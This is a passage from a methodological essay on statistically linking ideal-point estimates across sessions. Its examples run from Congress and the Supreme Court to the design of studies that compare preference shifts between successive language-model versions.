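| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.9 |

Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of links. Drift in a consistent direction grows in proportion to the number of links, and adding anchors does not reduce it if they all drift. For an analyst with twelve anchors, this drift is by far the larger problem after nine links.

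Keeping the same anchors throughout stops the random error from growing with each link. The link from session 1 to session 2 then subtracts the same session 2 cutpoints that the next link adds back, so only the errors from the first and last sessions remain. Keeping a core of items in every session is therefore better than replacing the anchors a few at a time, although steady drift in that core will still add up.

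Comparing California's legislators with Michigan's takes only two links, one with 14 bridges and one with eight, but the comparison is still no better than the weaker link.

### Limiting how far actors can move

Most members of Congress serve several terms, so successive sessions share hundreds of members, though some of them change their positions over time. DW-NOMINATE, the version of Poole and Rosenthal's program that compares different Congresses, allows for this by letting each member's position move along a straight line over a career. The overlapping careers then link the sessions on a common scale.

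A straight line suits gradual change. If a member stays at 0 for three Congresses and then jumps to 1 for two, the best-fitting line rises from −0.2 to 1.0, which looks like a steady drift. If the member is at 1 only in the middle Congress of five, the best-fitting line is flat at 0.2, which almost hides the temporary change. Fitting a straight line across successive versions of a language model would risk the same mistake, because retraining can change a model abruptly and a developer can reverse the change in the next release.

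Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, allow less regular movement. They studied 29 US Supreme Court justices and 3,450 non-unanimous cases between 1953 and 1999, with at most nine votes per case. They thought it too strong to assume that a justice's position stays constant for a whole career, while estimating each term separately would ignore the expected continuity between terms. They therefore used a random walk, in which a justice's position each term follows a normal distribution centred on the previous term's position. They concluded that many justices' positions had changed during their time on the Court.

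The amount of change such a model estimates depends partly on the step size the analyst assumes. Suppose that a justice was at 0 last term, and this term's votes alone give an estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.5. The model's estimate for this term is 0.40 if the random walk's steps have a standard deviation of 0.3, and 1.2 if the standard deviation is 1. The smaller value is reasonable for a judge with lifetime tenure who decides about 70 contested cases a year. Nobody has an equally good basis for choosing a step size between two versions of a language model, so an analyst who uses a random walk should report results for several step sizes.

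Martin and Quinn also criticise a simpler correction from an earlier study of the Court. Its researchers measured the percentage of liberal votes each justice cast, then subtracted the median change between terms from everyone's score. In the linking equation, this sets *A* to 1 and picks *B* by assuming the median change in the justices' positions is zero. Martin and Quinn point out that without estimating the individual cases, nobody can tell whether the correction removes the effect of a changing docket.

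Their method does not fully solve that problem either, according to *Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey, 2021). It assumes that the cutpoints of cases come from the same distribution every year. When the mix of cases changes, part of the shift in cutpoints shows up in the justices' scores. In the first section's example, the average cutpoint was −0.49 in one session and 0.66 in the next. An analyst who assumed equal averages would report that the actor who stayed at 0 had moved down by 1.15.

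Bailey argues that something like this happened with the Court of the early 1970s. Martin and Quinn's scores show it moving sharply to the right and reaching a conservative peak around the time it legalised abortion and banned the death penalty. Bailey's scores also show a move to the right, but in his the Court was still relatively liberal and was hearing cases with unusually liberal cutpoints. The history of those years makes his account more plausible, though we can't tell from the decisions alone exactly how far the Court moved.

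### Using the same question in different places

Bailey's scores depend on people taking positions on questions they did not formally vote on. He set out the approach in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions* (2007), which places presidents, members of Congress and justices on one scale. The Monkey Cage's *The Ideologies of Supreme Court Justices and Presidents* (2010) gives two examples. Barack Obama criticised the Court's decision in *Citizens United*, a campaign-finance case, so researchers can compare his position with the cutpoint that divided the justices. Justice Clarence Thomas said that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, was wrong, which links him to justices who left the Court before he arrived.

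The 2021 release has 42,415 observations of members of Congress taking positions on Supreme Court cases in legal briefs, public statements, roll calls and tweets. It also has 681 observations of presidents taking such positions and 2,380 of justices giving their views on earlier cases, along with 689,460 votes in Congress and 84,115 on the Court. The bridges from presidents and later justices are a small part of the data, but much of the comparability depends on them. They are also not a random sample, because politicians and judges choose which cases to comment on and may comment mainly on those they feel strongly about.

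Bailey adds a second kind of information that doesn't require a shared actor. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 extended the act of 1964, so anyone far enough to the left to support the later act should also support the earlier one, and the later act's cutpoint must be further left. He codes 277 votes in Congress and 360 Court cases as more or less conservative than another vote or case. These orderings don't give the distance between two cutpoints, but they rule out many values of *B*. An analyst of language models could use them wherever one policy plainly goes further than another, as a tax rise of 5 percent goes further than one of 2 percent.

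Bailey also restricts the data to a fairly stable set of issues, mainly race, crime and culture. Segregationist senators of the 1950s look like moderates on the main dimension of NOMINATE because that dimension mostly reflected party loyalty. No choice of *A* and *B* can properly link those scores to the Court's, because the two scales measure different things.

Repeated votes in the United Nations General Assembly can link sessions without the need for public statements. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten estimated a new position for every state in every year from 1946 to 2012, on a scale of support for the US-led liberal order. *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* (Häge and Hug, 2016) reports that Bailey and colleagues connected the years through resolutions with very similar contents from several sessions. Each of these resolutions has the same cutpoint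 whenever it returns, so a state that changes its vote has moved, apart from random error. Bailey and colleagues report that their estimates are less sensitive to changes in the agenda than older measures, and that the choice of measure affects conclusions about whether democracies avoid fighting one another.

Häge and Hug call this method's assumptions very strong. The same single dimension has to divide the states every year, and positions have to translate into votes on the repeated resolutions in the same way each time. Häge and Hug cite two assessments of similar work on American politics, by Jessee and by Lewis and Tausanovitch, which found that such assumptions almost never held. This is a serious warning, but the work assessed involved different actors and questions, and repeated UN resolutions are closer to identical items than most bridges are.

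In their data, only about 10 to 50 percent of General Assembly resolutions came to a recorded vote, depending on the year, and most of the rest passed by consensus. If a repeated resolution becomes uncontroversial and starts to pass without a vote, the analyst loses it as an anchor and is left with the ones on which states still disagree. The same thing can happen with language models when every new version starts giving the same answer to an old item.

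In *Anchors Away*, Asmussen and Jo (2016) apply the idea to Congress to avoid assuming anything about how legislators' positions change. They match roll calls in one chamber and session with roll calls on identical bills in another, or with legislators' decisions to cosponsor those bills (publicly sign on as supporters). They use these matches to estimate positions in both chambers for ten Congresses, starting in 1991.

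An item can still change when its wording stays the same. If the status quo changes but the bill does not, the cutpoint moves. For example, if a bill at 1 faces a status quo at 0, the cutpoint is 0.5. If the status quo later falls to −1, the cutpoint falls to 0 and the discrimination doubles, because the two outcomes are now twice as far apart. A questionnaire item such as "raise the minimum wage to $15" has the same problem if the current minimum wage changes between sessions. Stating the alternative in both sessions removes much of this problem.

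### Estimating which actors stayed put

When two sessions share no items, they have to be linked through actors who appear in both. Shor, Berry and McCarty chose these actors in advance, as did Shor and McCarty (2011) in later work on the states. Lofland and colleagues instead estimate which actors kept the same position. Their model gives each senator either one position for the whole term or two positions, one before Jeffords left his party and one after. It requires at least two senators to have a single position, which is the minimum for one dimension, and calculates the probability that each senator does.

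This approach also accounts for the number of comparisons. Testing 100 senators separately at the usual 5 percent level would produce about five apparent changes even if no senator had moved. Clinton and colleagues' separate fits had suggested that about ten senators, including both party leaders, had moved. Lofland and colleagues found evidence that switching party might affect a senator's voting, but no evidence that gaining or losing the majority did. Some of the apparent changes in the earlier fits probably resulted from the separate scales and the many comparisons.

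In *Multiple Ideal Points*, Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland extend the model to any number of groups of votes, such as votes on defence and on agriculture. They call a legislator with the same position in every group a full stayer. Moser and colleagues say that two well-chosen anchors are enough in one dimension, but an analyst who fixes the two party whips at −1 and 1 in every group cannot test whether the whips vote consistently across subjects.

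Estimating which actors stayed put still requires assuming that most actors do not move, or at least do not move together. Suppose ten actors answer in both sessions, and six move up by 0.5 while four stay. The same answers would result if the six had stayed, the four had moved down by 0.5, and the new items' cutpoints were all 0.5 lower. A model that favours few movers will tend to fit the second account and so misclassify every actor. This could easily happen with language models, for example if most developers adopted a similar training method in the same year.

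Other researchers look for anchors outside the group whose movement they want to measure. Treier, in *Comparing Ideal Points Across Institutions and Time*, finds the usual restrictions on legislators too tight and instead uses interest groups, including the American Conservative Union, as the shared actors. These groups take positions on votes in both chambers, but Shor and colleagues note that the groups do not choose those votes at random. Also, like the actor who said yes to all five items, a group that takes the conservative side on every vote it scores has no finite estimate without a prior, so it constrains the scale only weakly.

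*Towards a General Methodology of Bridging Ideological Spaces* (2020) creates synthetic anchors, rather than searching for natural ones, by transferring a few individuals from one group to the other. It uses them to link voters with politicians in the United States and Japan. *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites* identifies separate problems with linking these groups. The results of the synthetic-anchor method resemble those of existing methods, which is encouraging but does not rule out errors that all the methods share.

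### A shift that no choice data can reveal

All these methods measure only relative movement. If every position and cutpoint in the second session rises by the same amount, every probability stays the same, just as when an analyst moves the origin of a single scale. Adding items, actors or repeated draws cannot reveal such a shift, because the predicted probabilities are the same with or without it.

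The worked example, without the drifted anchor, has a second reading of this kind. The analyst assumed that the three anchors stayed at −1, 0 and 1 and concluded that the new version was 0.5 above the old one. If all three anchors had instead moved down by 0.5, to −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, *A* would still be 2, but *B* would be 1.5, and the new version would be at 0.3, the same as the old one. The anchors fit perfectly under both readings, so checking the anchors against one another cannot show which reading is correct.

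Shared actors have the same limit. If every senator moves right by the same amount after an election and all the bills are new, the senators will appear to have stayed put and the bills to have moved left. The analyst could detect the change from a few repeated bills, provided that their cutpoints had not moved too. With both kinds of anchor, the analyst can detect a shift in one relative to the other, but not a shift of both together.

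Information from outside the table can make one interpretation more believable. For example, a developer's records might show that the weights of an old version have not changed, or an item might describe a policy whose alternative is fixed in the text. Without it, the analyst can report that the new version moved by 0.5 relative to the named anchors, but should not call this a change in absolute position.

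## Choosing and testing anchors for AI model versions

An analyst can put old questions to a new version of a language model, and new questions to an old version for as long as someone serves its weights, whereas a senator who retired in 1990 cannot vote on this year's bills. If both versions answer every question in the same week, the analyst can estimate the distance between them without anchors. The analyst still needs anchors to compare either version with earlier results, or to compare the two versions when the old one is no longer available.

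Hosted models can disappear quickly. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Of the 44 models that had answered an earlier set of prompts in July 2026, three were no longer available in September and October. Three models in the final panel, including Claude 3 Haiku, answered the original 31 prompts but none of the 65 newer ones, so they cannot connect the two sets. Storing a copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem.

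### What can change between releases

An anchor needs exactly the same wording every time. In Parikh's data, diamond made up 30 percent of the answers to "Name a gemstone", but 88 percent when a smaller panel of 44 models was given the phrase "a precious stone". When Huang reworded the whole question in his moral dilemmas instead of changing one verb, GPT-5.6 Luna's average position hardly moved, but its pull towards the affirmative answer fell from 0.42 to 0.13.

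Two model versions can run at different settings even when the analyst requests the same ones. Parikh tried to repeat the census at temperature 0, which should remove most of the variety in a model's answers. The variety did not fall on 47 of the 105 routes, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. An analyst who requests temperature 0 for an old and a new version may therefore get it for only one of them.

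Default reasoning settings can also affect comparisons between versions. Parikh scores how unusual a model's answers are in bits, where one extra bit means other models give those answers half as often. For 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits under default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off. If a new version reasons by default and its predecessor did not, it may seem to have moved towards the consensus when only the default has changed.

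Published items can enter the training data of later versions. Huang considers this plausible for his own dilemmas, most of which come from earlier studies. A newer version may have trained on the questions and on years of commentary about how models should answer them. Keeping some items unpublished helps, although an item is no longer fully private once the analyst sends it to a hosted model.

A developer may also train a model on the topic that auditors test. Suppose a developer trains its new version to stay neutral on abortion. The change in its answers on abortion is real, but it is weak evidence about its answers on taxation. If most of the anchors are about abortion, the link will count their change as zero and shift everything else to compensate.

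A model may respond differently when a prompt resembles a well-known questionnaire. This could shift the answers to all the familiar items in the same direction, leaving them consistent with one another. The analyst can check for this by comparing answers to familiar items with answers to new ones on the same topics.

### One identifier, different behaviour

An old version is a good anchor only if it has not changed. According to Huang, Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model identifier. The surrounding software, such as the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, may still change, but Anthropic describes the effects as minor. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the same identifier in June and August 2026, using 768 matched trials.

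| Measure | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text at the low-effort setting | 279 characters | 0 characters |
| Effect of the order of the answers | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of asking "oppose" instead of "approve" | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Two dilemmas about a vet | Answered | Refused |

The fall in the order effect was measured on only 11 matched groups of trials, so its size is uncertain, though two larger comparisons found falls of 41 and 48 percent. Huang used the same client and an almost identical template in both months, so a change of client is unlikely to explain the results. A change in the provider's serving software would explain them, but he could not inspect that software. The effect of "oppose" showed no apparent change, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the fall in the order effect.

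Answers can differ between sessions without drift. Huang also sent three other models identical prompts again after a delay. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time after four weeks, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6 percent of the time after three to 14 days. Luna's agreement was no higher after three days than after two weeks, which suggests random sampling more than gradual change. Luna's average position moved by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. Averages over many items are therefore a better test of stability than individual answers.

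*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a sharper change between runs that used the same GPT-4o identifier. Liu's program chose among 11 prompting styles, such as solving a problem step by step. GPT-4o compared each response with a baseline, and the program then raised or lowered the weight of the style used. A score measured how far weights learned on text tasks carried over to descriptions of visual tasks. In eight runs in May 2026, the score averaged 1.18 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. In eight runs in June, it was exactly zero every time.

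A fault in the pipeline seems at least as likely as a silent model update, which Liu calls the only plausible explanation. In this design wins and losses both change the weights, so two separate training runs should almost never end with identical weights, whatever GPT-4o prefers. Exact zeros would appear if GPT-4o's verdicts never reached the program. Both batches went through a third-party proxy, and when Liu used a different route on 27 June, the effect returned in all ten runs. Liu also excludes another GPT-4o result, with zero accuracy, as a data artefact. The difference between May and June is far too large to be chance, but either a model update or a pipeline fault could have caused it.

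Parikh found much more stability across many models. For the 41 models still available in the autumn, the pooled answers to the original 31 prompts differed from July's by 0.031 bits per prompt, compared with 0.028 between random halves of the same data. The most common answer changed for two prompts. Because this comparison pools all the models, changes in a few of them could cancel out or go unnoticed. Analysts can reasonably expect an identifier to behave consistently over a few months, but those who use an old version as an anchor should repeat some of its old items to check.

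### Items that no longer divide the models

A perfectly stable item is useless as an anchor if every version gives the same answer. In Parikh's census, 95 percent of answers to "Name a tree" were "oak". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. The census shows how closely models can agree even when hundreds of answers are acceptable, though naming a tree differs from choosing between two policies.

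Agreement among versions makes a two-answer item less informative. If each of 20 versions has a 95 percent chance of giving the common answer, there is a 36 percent chance that all 20 give it, and the item then has no finite cutpoint. Even when the answers differ, an item that a version answers one way 95 percent of the time adds only about a fifth as much precision as an equally discriminating item that it answers each way half the time.

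Replacing the dominant option in a lopsided item may produce another lopsided item. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, they chose mustard 91 percent of the time, and when they named an inventor other than Edison, they chose Tesla 95 percent of the time.

Some items also become less informative with each release. In categories where one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total, the oldest models in the major families averaged 1.04 bits and the newest 0.48. However, Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from flagships, and several recent Claude models gave less conventional answers than their predecessors. The analyst should therefore check each anchor's split at every session. Most anchors should divide the reference panel fairly evenly, with a few at more extreme cutpoints.

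### Testing whether an anchor still works the same way

An item shows *differential item functioning* if two groups of actors respond to it differently despite holding the same position. For example, a new refusal rule might make recent versions avoid any option containing the word "ban", regardless of their other choices on that policy. Keeping the wording fixed, as Timoneda did when comparing Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, does not rule this out.

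The standard test compares a group of old versions with a group of new ones:

1. Fit the choice model to all the answers, giving each anchor one cutpoint and one discrimination for both groups. Let the versions' positions differ freely.
2. Choose one anchor and give it a separate cutpoint and discrimination for the new versions. Keep the same parameters across groups for the other anchors, and refit.
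3. Calculate twice the rise in the logarithm of the likelihood. If the anchor has not changed, this figure exceeds 5.99 only about 5 percent of the time in large samples.
4. Repeat for every anchor, raising the threshold to allow for the number of tests. With 12 anchors it becomes about 11.
5. Drop the anchor with the largest figure above the threshold, refit, and test the others again. Stop when no anchor exceeds the threshold.
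6. Re-estimate all the positions using the remaining anchors. The dropped items can stay in the data with separate parameters for each group.

The procedure works only if most of the anchors are stable. Suppose there are six anchors and 20 versions in each group, and each cutpoint has a standard error of 0.3, as in the previous section. To keep the arithmetic simple, we let only cutpoints change, which gives a threshold of about 7 for six tests. The table ignores chance variation.

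| What happened | Improvement from freeing a stable anchor | Improvement from freeing a drifted anchor | Anchors left at the end | Error in new versions' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutpoint of six rose by 2 | 0.7 | 18.5 | The five stable ones | None |
| Four cutpoints of six rose by 2 | 11.9 | 3.0 | The four drifted ones | 2 units too low |

If four of six anchors drift together, the procedure removes the two stable ones because they differ from the majority. The remaining four fit perfectly, so the final fit doesn't reveal the drift. Training aimed at one topic could easily cause this if most anchors cover that topic. Spreading the anchors over several topics makes it less likely, and the analyst can also free all the items on a topic at once to check whether they shifted together.

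The test also needs several versions in each group. With five versions per group instead of 20, the improvement from freeing the single drifted anchor falls from 18.5 to 4.6, so the test would miss a drift of two units. With only one new version, the test cannot distinguish anchor drift from a quirk of that version.

Adding more versions from the same developer helps less than adding the same number of unrelated models. Parikh looked at which models gave the same uncommon answers. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match was another model from the same family, compared with about 43 expected by chance. If all the new versions in the test come from one developer, a quirk they share will look like a drifting item, so the groups should include models from several developers.

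### Measuring change in a single item

A simpler statistic asks whether one version's answers to an item differ from another's by more than chance would explain. Clinical psychologists use the *reliable change index* to judge whether a patient has really improved. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied it to 2,000 test questions with correct answers, asking each model every question ten times. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two versions' shares of correct answers, the index is

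(*p*₂ − *p*₁) / *S*,

where *S* is the standard error of the difference. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as reliable change.

The overall score rose by only 2.8 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, two small open-weight models from Alibaba, but 306 questions were classed by the index as reliably improved and 254 as reliably worse. For half of these questions, the share of correct answers changed by at least 0.9, far more than would be expected from chance with ten draws. A stable average can therefore hide large changes in individual items, and the same could be true of a set of anchors.

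The index is less trustworthy for smaller changes, because Cacioli uses a single *S* for all the questions in a comparison. For the other pair, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, *S* is 0.085, so a change of two answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both versions answer an item at even odds, two sets of ten draws will differ by at least two answers about half the time. Cacioli considers the single value conservative because using separate values by difficulty flagged more questions overall. The single value can still wrongly flag unchanged items near even odds, which are the most useful as anchors.

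A better *S* for an item can be calculated from its own answers as √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*K* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*K*), where *K* is the number of draws per version. When *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0.5, ten draws give an *S* of 0.22, so only a change of about 0.44 counts. With 40 draws, the smallest change that counts is about 0.22.

Even a reliable change is not evidence that an item has drifted. Suppose a version really moves from 0 to 0.5, and three stable items each have a discrimination of 2.

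| Cutpoint | Probability of yes at 0 | Probability of yes at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With 100 draws per version, we would expect a reliable change only in the item whose cutpoint is at 0. An analyst who dropped that item as unstable would lose the best evidence that the version's position had changed. The test for differential item functioning avoids this mistake because it checks whether an item changed by more or less than the version's new position predicts. The reliable change index is still useful for comparing an old version with its own earlier answers, because the expected change in that case is zero.

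### Separating a drifting judge from a drifting model

When a model answers in free text, researchers often use a second model, called a judge, to classify or score the answers. A change in the judge can then look like a change in the model under study. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of responses that people have already scored. Since neither the responses nor the human scores change, any lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

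Li's monitor tests for such a shift by starting with a stake of 1 and betting on each re-scored response that the gap has moved from its initial value. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 20. The monitor uses a higher threshold when it tracks several scores. This guarantee holds however often the analyst checks the result. By contrast, repeating an ordinary 5 percent significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the data streams where nothing had changed.

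A separate monitor watches the scores of new responses. If only that monitor raises an alarm, Li's rule attributes the alarm to a change in the system under study. If the monitor on the fixed responses also raises an alarm, earlier or within a set period afterwards, the rule attributes it to a change in the judge.

Li tested the method by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the rule attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset of text summaries.

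For a study of preferences, the fixed set could be free-text answers from old model versions, with human labels for the side each answer took. It should include hedged and unusual answers, because it can reveal changes only in how the judge treats the kinds of answer it contains. If the judge and the model change at about the same time, the rule detects only the judge's change, so the analyst has to correct the judge and then test the model again. These steps are unnecessary when a fixed program reads a single-letter answer.

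### Why capabilities are easier to link

Researchers already link large numbers of model versions on a scale of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics. Their formula has the same shape as the choice model for yes-or-no items:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

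*C* is the model's capability, and *D* and *α* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model scores 50 percent when *C* equals *D*, so *D* works like a cutpoint.

The data cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. Models tested on several benchmarks link the results on a common scale, and Ho and colleagues dropped any model tested on three or fewer. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, although many benchmarks are too hard for GPT-4 or too easy for GPT-5 to be informative about both.

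The capability scale also shows a form of differential item functioning. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If SWE-bench Verified were the only benchmark connecting Claude models to the others, the whole family would appear more capable than it is. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. A preference item that nearly every version answers the same way has a similarly uncertain cutpoint.

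Preference items are harder to link, partly because there is less to check the result against. Newer flagship models are usually more capable, so a link that put GPT-5 below GPT-4 in capability would be plainly wrong. Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with independent data on how long people take to do the tasks that models can complete, and the scale accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the logarithm of those times. There is no comparable reason to expect a new version to be to the left or right of its predecessor.

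The shift in preferences may also be small compared with the drift in an anchor, whereas capabilities at the frontier have risen by about 0.55 units a year. A benchmark score averages many questions (about 16,000 for the general-knowledge test MMLU), so a quirk in one hardly matters, but a preference item is usually a single question. Its meaning may also depend on current policy, while the correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same. Capability anchors can drift too, because developers train models to do well on benchmarks, but the likely direction of that error is known.

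### A design for comparing two releases

Suppose an analyst tested version A in March and wants to know in September whether its successor, version B, is different. Version A is still available.

| Part of the study | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 60 items from March, ten on each of six topics, with unchanged wording | They connect the results to March and allow a test of each topic |
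| New items | 60 unpublished items on the same six topics | They can reveal the effects of training on, or recognition of, the old items |
| Versions | A, B and 20 others from several developers, including stored open-weight models | They allow estimates of the items' parameters and tests for drift |
| Settings | The same language, system prompt, client and reasoning mode as in March, then a second round with each version's defaults | They separate a change in the model from a change in how people normally use it |

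Every version answers all 120 items in both orders, twice per order, for a total of 480 calls per version under each set of settings. The analyst mixes the calls to A and B over the same days so that a temporary service fault is less likely to affect only one version. The analyst excludes versions with widespread position lock from the fit.

Before comparing A with B, the analyst checks whether A's answers to the anchors changed between March and September. If they clearly changed, A is not a safe link to the March results, but its September answers can still be compared with B's. If the stored open-weight models' answers changed too, the cause is probably the analyst's own prompts or software.

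The analyst next tests the anchors for differential item functioning between older and newer versions. With ten versions in each group, a single anchor has to drift by about two units before its test is more likely than not to flag it. If all ten anchors on a topic drift together, a drift of about 0.55 units is enough for the topic test to do so. The topic tests are therefore more useful here, and an anchor that passes its own test may still have drifted.

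If the items have a discrimination of 2 and cutpoints spread evenly over four units around A and B, 120 items place each version with a standard error of about 0.13, counting one answer per item. The standard error of the difference between A and B is then about 0.19, or 0.26 with only 60 items. Errors in the item estimates would add to these figures. The results might look like this:

| Comparison | Estimated shift | Standard error |
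|---|---|---|
| B minus A, all 120 items | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| B minus A, 60 anchors | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| B minus A, 60 new items | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| B minus A, all items, default settings | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| A in September minus A in March, anchors | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The overall shift of 0.50 is more than twice its standard error, and there is no sign that A changed. However, the shift is much larger on the new items than on the anchors, by 0.56 with a standard error of 0.37. That gap could be chance, but it could also mean that B's training included the published items or that B responds differently to a familiar test. The analyst should report both figures, along with the range under different treatments of refusals and the result without any topic that failed its test. Testing another 60 unpublished items would show whether the larger shift persists.

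## Assumptions about spatial structure and how to test them

The comparison of versions A and B depended on two assumptions, that all the versions differ along one line and that each version has a single position on it. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

Each version can rank policies consistently even when no single line fits all the versions. Suppose one version ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If the versions and policies all lay on one line, and each version preferred closer policies, no version could rank the middle policy last, because one of the outer policies would always be further away. But each policy comes last for one of the versions, so none of them can be in the middle.

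Each version's average answers can fit a common line closely even if the version switches between several orderings from one draw to the next. The program then reports a position that may not match the version's ordering on any single draw.

The assumptions about the number of dimensions, the independence of answers and the shape of the items all concern the common space, while transitivity is an assumption about each version's own choices.

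### The number of dimensions

In a one-dimensional model, an actor's position on one subject determines its position on every other subject, apart from random error. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated position is roughly an average across subjects, weighted by the number of items on each. Suppose a new version moves one unit to the right on economic questions and one unit to the left on social questions. A questionnaire split evenly between the two will show no change. One with 80 percent economic items will show a move of about 0.6 units to the right, and one with 80 percent social items will show a move of about 0.6 units to the left.

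The most direct test is to hide about a tenth of the answers at random, fit models with one, two and three dimensions to the rest, and check how well each model predicts the hidden answers. An extra dimension almost always improves the fit to the visible answers, so that fit is a poor guide to how many dimensions are needed.

An older test calculates the correlation between every pair of items across actors, then splits the total variation into uncorrelated directions. Each direction's eigenvalue measures how much variation it accounts for, so one large eigenvalue followed by many small ones suggests a single dimension. Random answers also produce uneven eigenvalues, so the analyst should compare the results with those from shuffled data of the same size. With 120 unrelated items, the largest eigenvalue is about 2.3 for 440 actors but about 11 for 22. The eigenvalues for 120 items add up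 to 120, so a second dimension that accounts for 5 percent of the variation has an eigenvalue of 6. The test could distinguish that dimension from noise with 440 legislators but not with 22 model versions.

Quirks shared by models from the same developer weaken the test further. If the 22 versions come from four developers, the table may contain little more than four distinct actors. Three dimensions are enough to describe any differences among four actors, and those dimensions may only separate the developers' styles.

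Held-out prediction has a similar weakness. When the analyst hides one version's answer, a near-twin's answer to the same item usually stays visible, so a dimension that merely identifies the family will predict the hidden answer well. In a stricter test, the analyst estimates the item parameters without one family, uses half of that family's answers to place its versions, and predicts the other half. Even this test cannot detect a dimension on which all current versions agree. If a later release differs from the others on that dimension, the change will appear in the one-dimensional model as noise or as movement along the existing line.

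The analyst can also define the subjects in advance and use the model by Moser and colleagues, which lets a legislator's position vary from subject to subject. Its prior favours a small number of distinct positions, so it gives a legislator different positions on two subjects only when the votes support this. The analyst can then calculate the probability that a legislator holds the same position on every subject. With AI model versions in place of legislators, this method could show that a new release changed position on immigration but on no other subject. It would need a reasonable number of items on each subject, and it would miss any division that cuts across the chosen subjects.

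### Answers that depend on one another

The choice model also requires *local independence*. Once an actor's position is known, its answer to one item should give no further information about its answer to another.

Near-duplicate items break the assumption of independent errors, just as repeated draws on one item do. Suppose a questionnaire contains 20 distinct questions in five wordings each, for 100 items in total. If the items have a discrimination of 2 and cutpoints spread evenly over four units, the program reports a standard error of 0.14. The true standard error depends on how strongly the errors on the five wordings correlate.

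| Correlation between errors on the same question | Equivalent number of independent items | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 45 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 29 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.32 |

Near-duplicate items can also change what the line measures. Answers to them correlate more strongly with one another than with answers to the other items, so the program may give them high discriminations and make the line reflect their subject more. If 20 of 60 items are about rent control, the line may largely measure attitudes to rent control.

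To look for dependence between items, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each answer and correlates the residuals across versions for each pair. With 22 versions, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.22. The 120 items form 7,140 pairs, and about 357 would exceed an ordinary 5 percent threshold by chance. The analyst should therefore list the suspicious pairs beforehand, such as items on the same policy or with the same phrase. The analyst can also calculate standard errors by resampling whole sets of related items, which does not require finding every dependent pair.

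### Items that both extremes reject

In the standard model, the probability of a yes to a given item either rises or falls steadily as an actor's position moves right along the scale. This follows when actors compare two fixed outcomes and prefer the closer one. It can fail when actors judge a proposal by its distance from what they want.

The US Supreme Court case *Paroline v. United States* (2014) concerned how much one offender should pay a victim whom many people had harmed. The majority compromised and required him to pay for his share of the harm. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, one of the most liberal justices, dissented because she wanted him to pay for all of it. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other conservatives dissented because they thought he should pay nothing. A table of votes records these opposite positions as the same vote.

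The standard model can badly misplace an extreme actor who rejects compromises for not going far enough. In one example, 20 ordinary items have a discrimination of 2 and cutpoints spread evenly from −1.9 to 1.9, and yes is the right-wing answer. Five more items are compromise bills that the moderate left supports and the right opposes. The model treats these as having a cutpoint at 0, with no as the right-wing answer. An actor at −1 supports all five bills, and the model places it at about −1.1. An actor at −2 rejects all five because they don't go far enough, and the model places it at about −0.85, to the right of the more moderate actor.

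*Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) addresses this with the generalized graded unfolding model, which Roberts, Donoghue and Laughlin developed for surveys in 2000. The model splits each observed answer into two unobserved ones. An actor can say no because the proposal is too far to the actor's left or right, and can say yes from either side of the proposal. The model adds the probabilities of the two kinds of yes to get the overall probability of a yes.

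For an item with two answers, let *d* be the actor's position minus the item's centre, *h* half the width of the region of support, and *β* the discrimination. The four unobserved answers have these weights:

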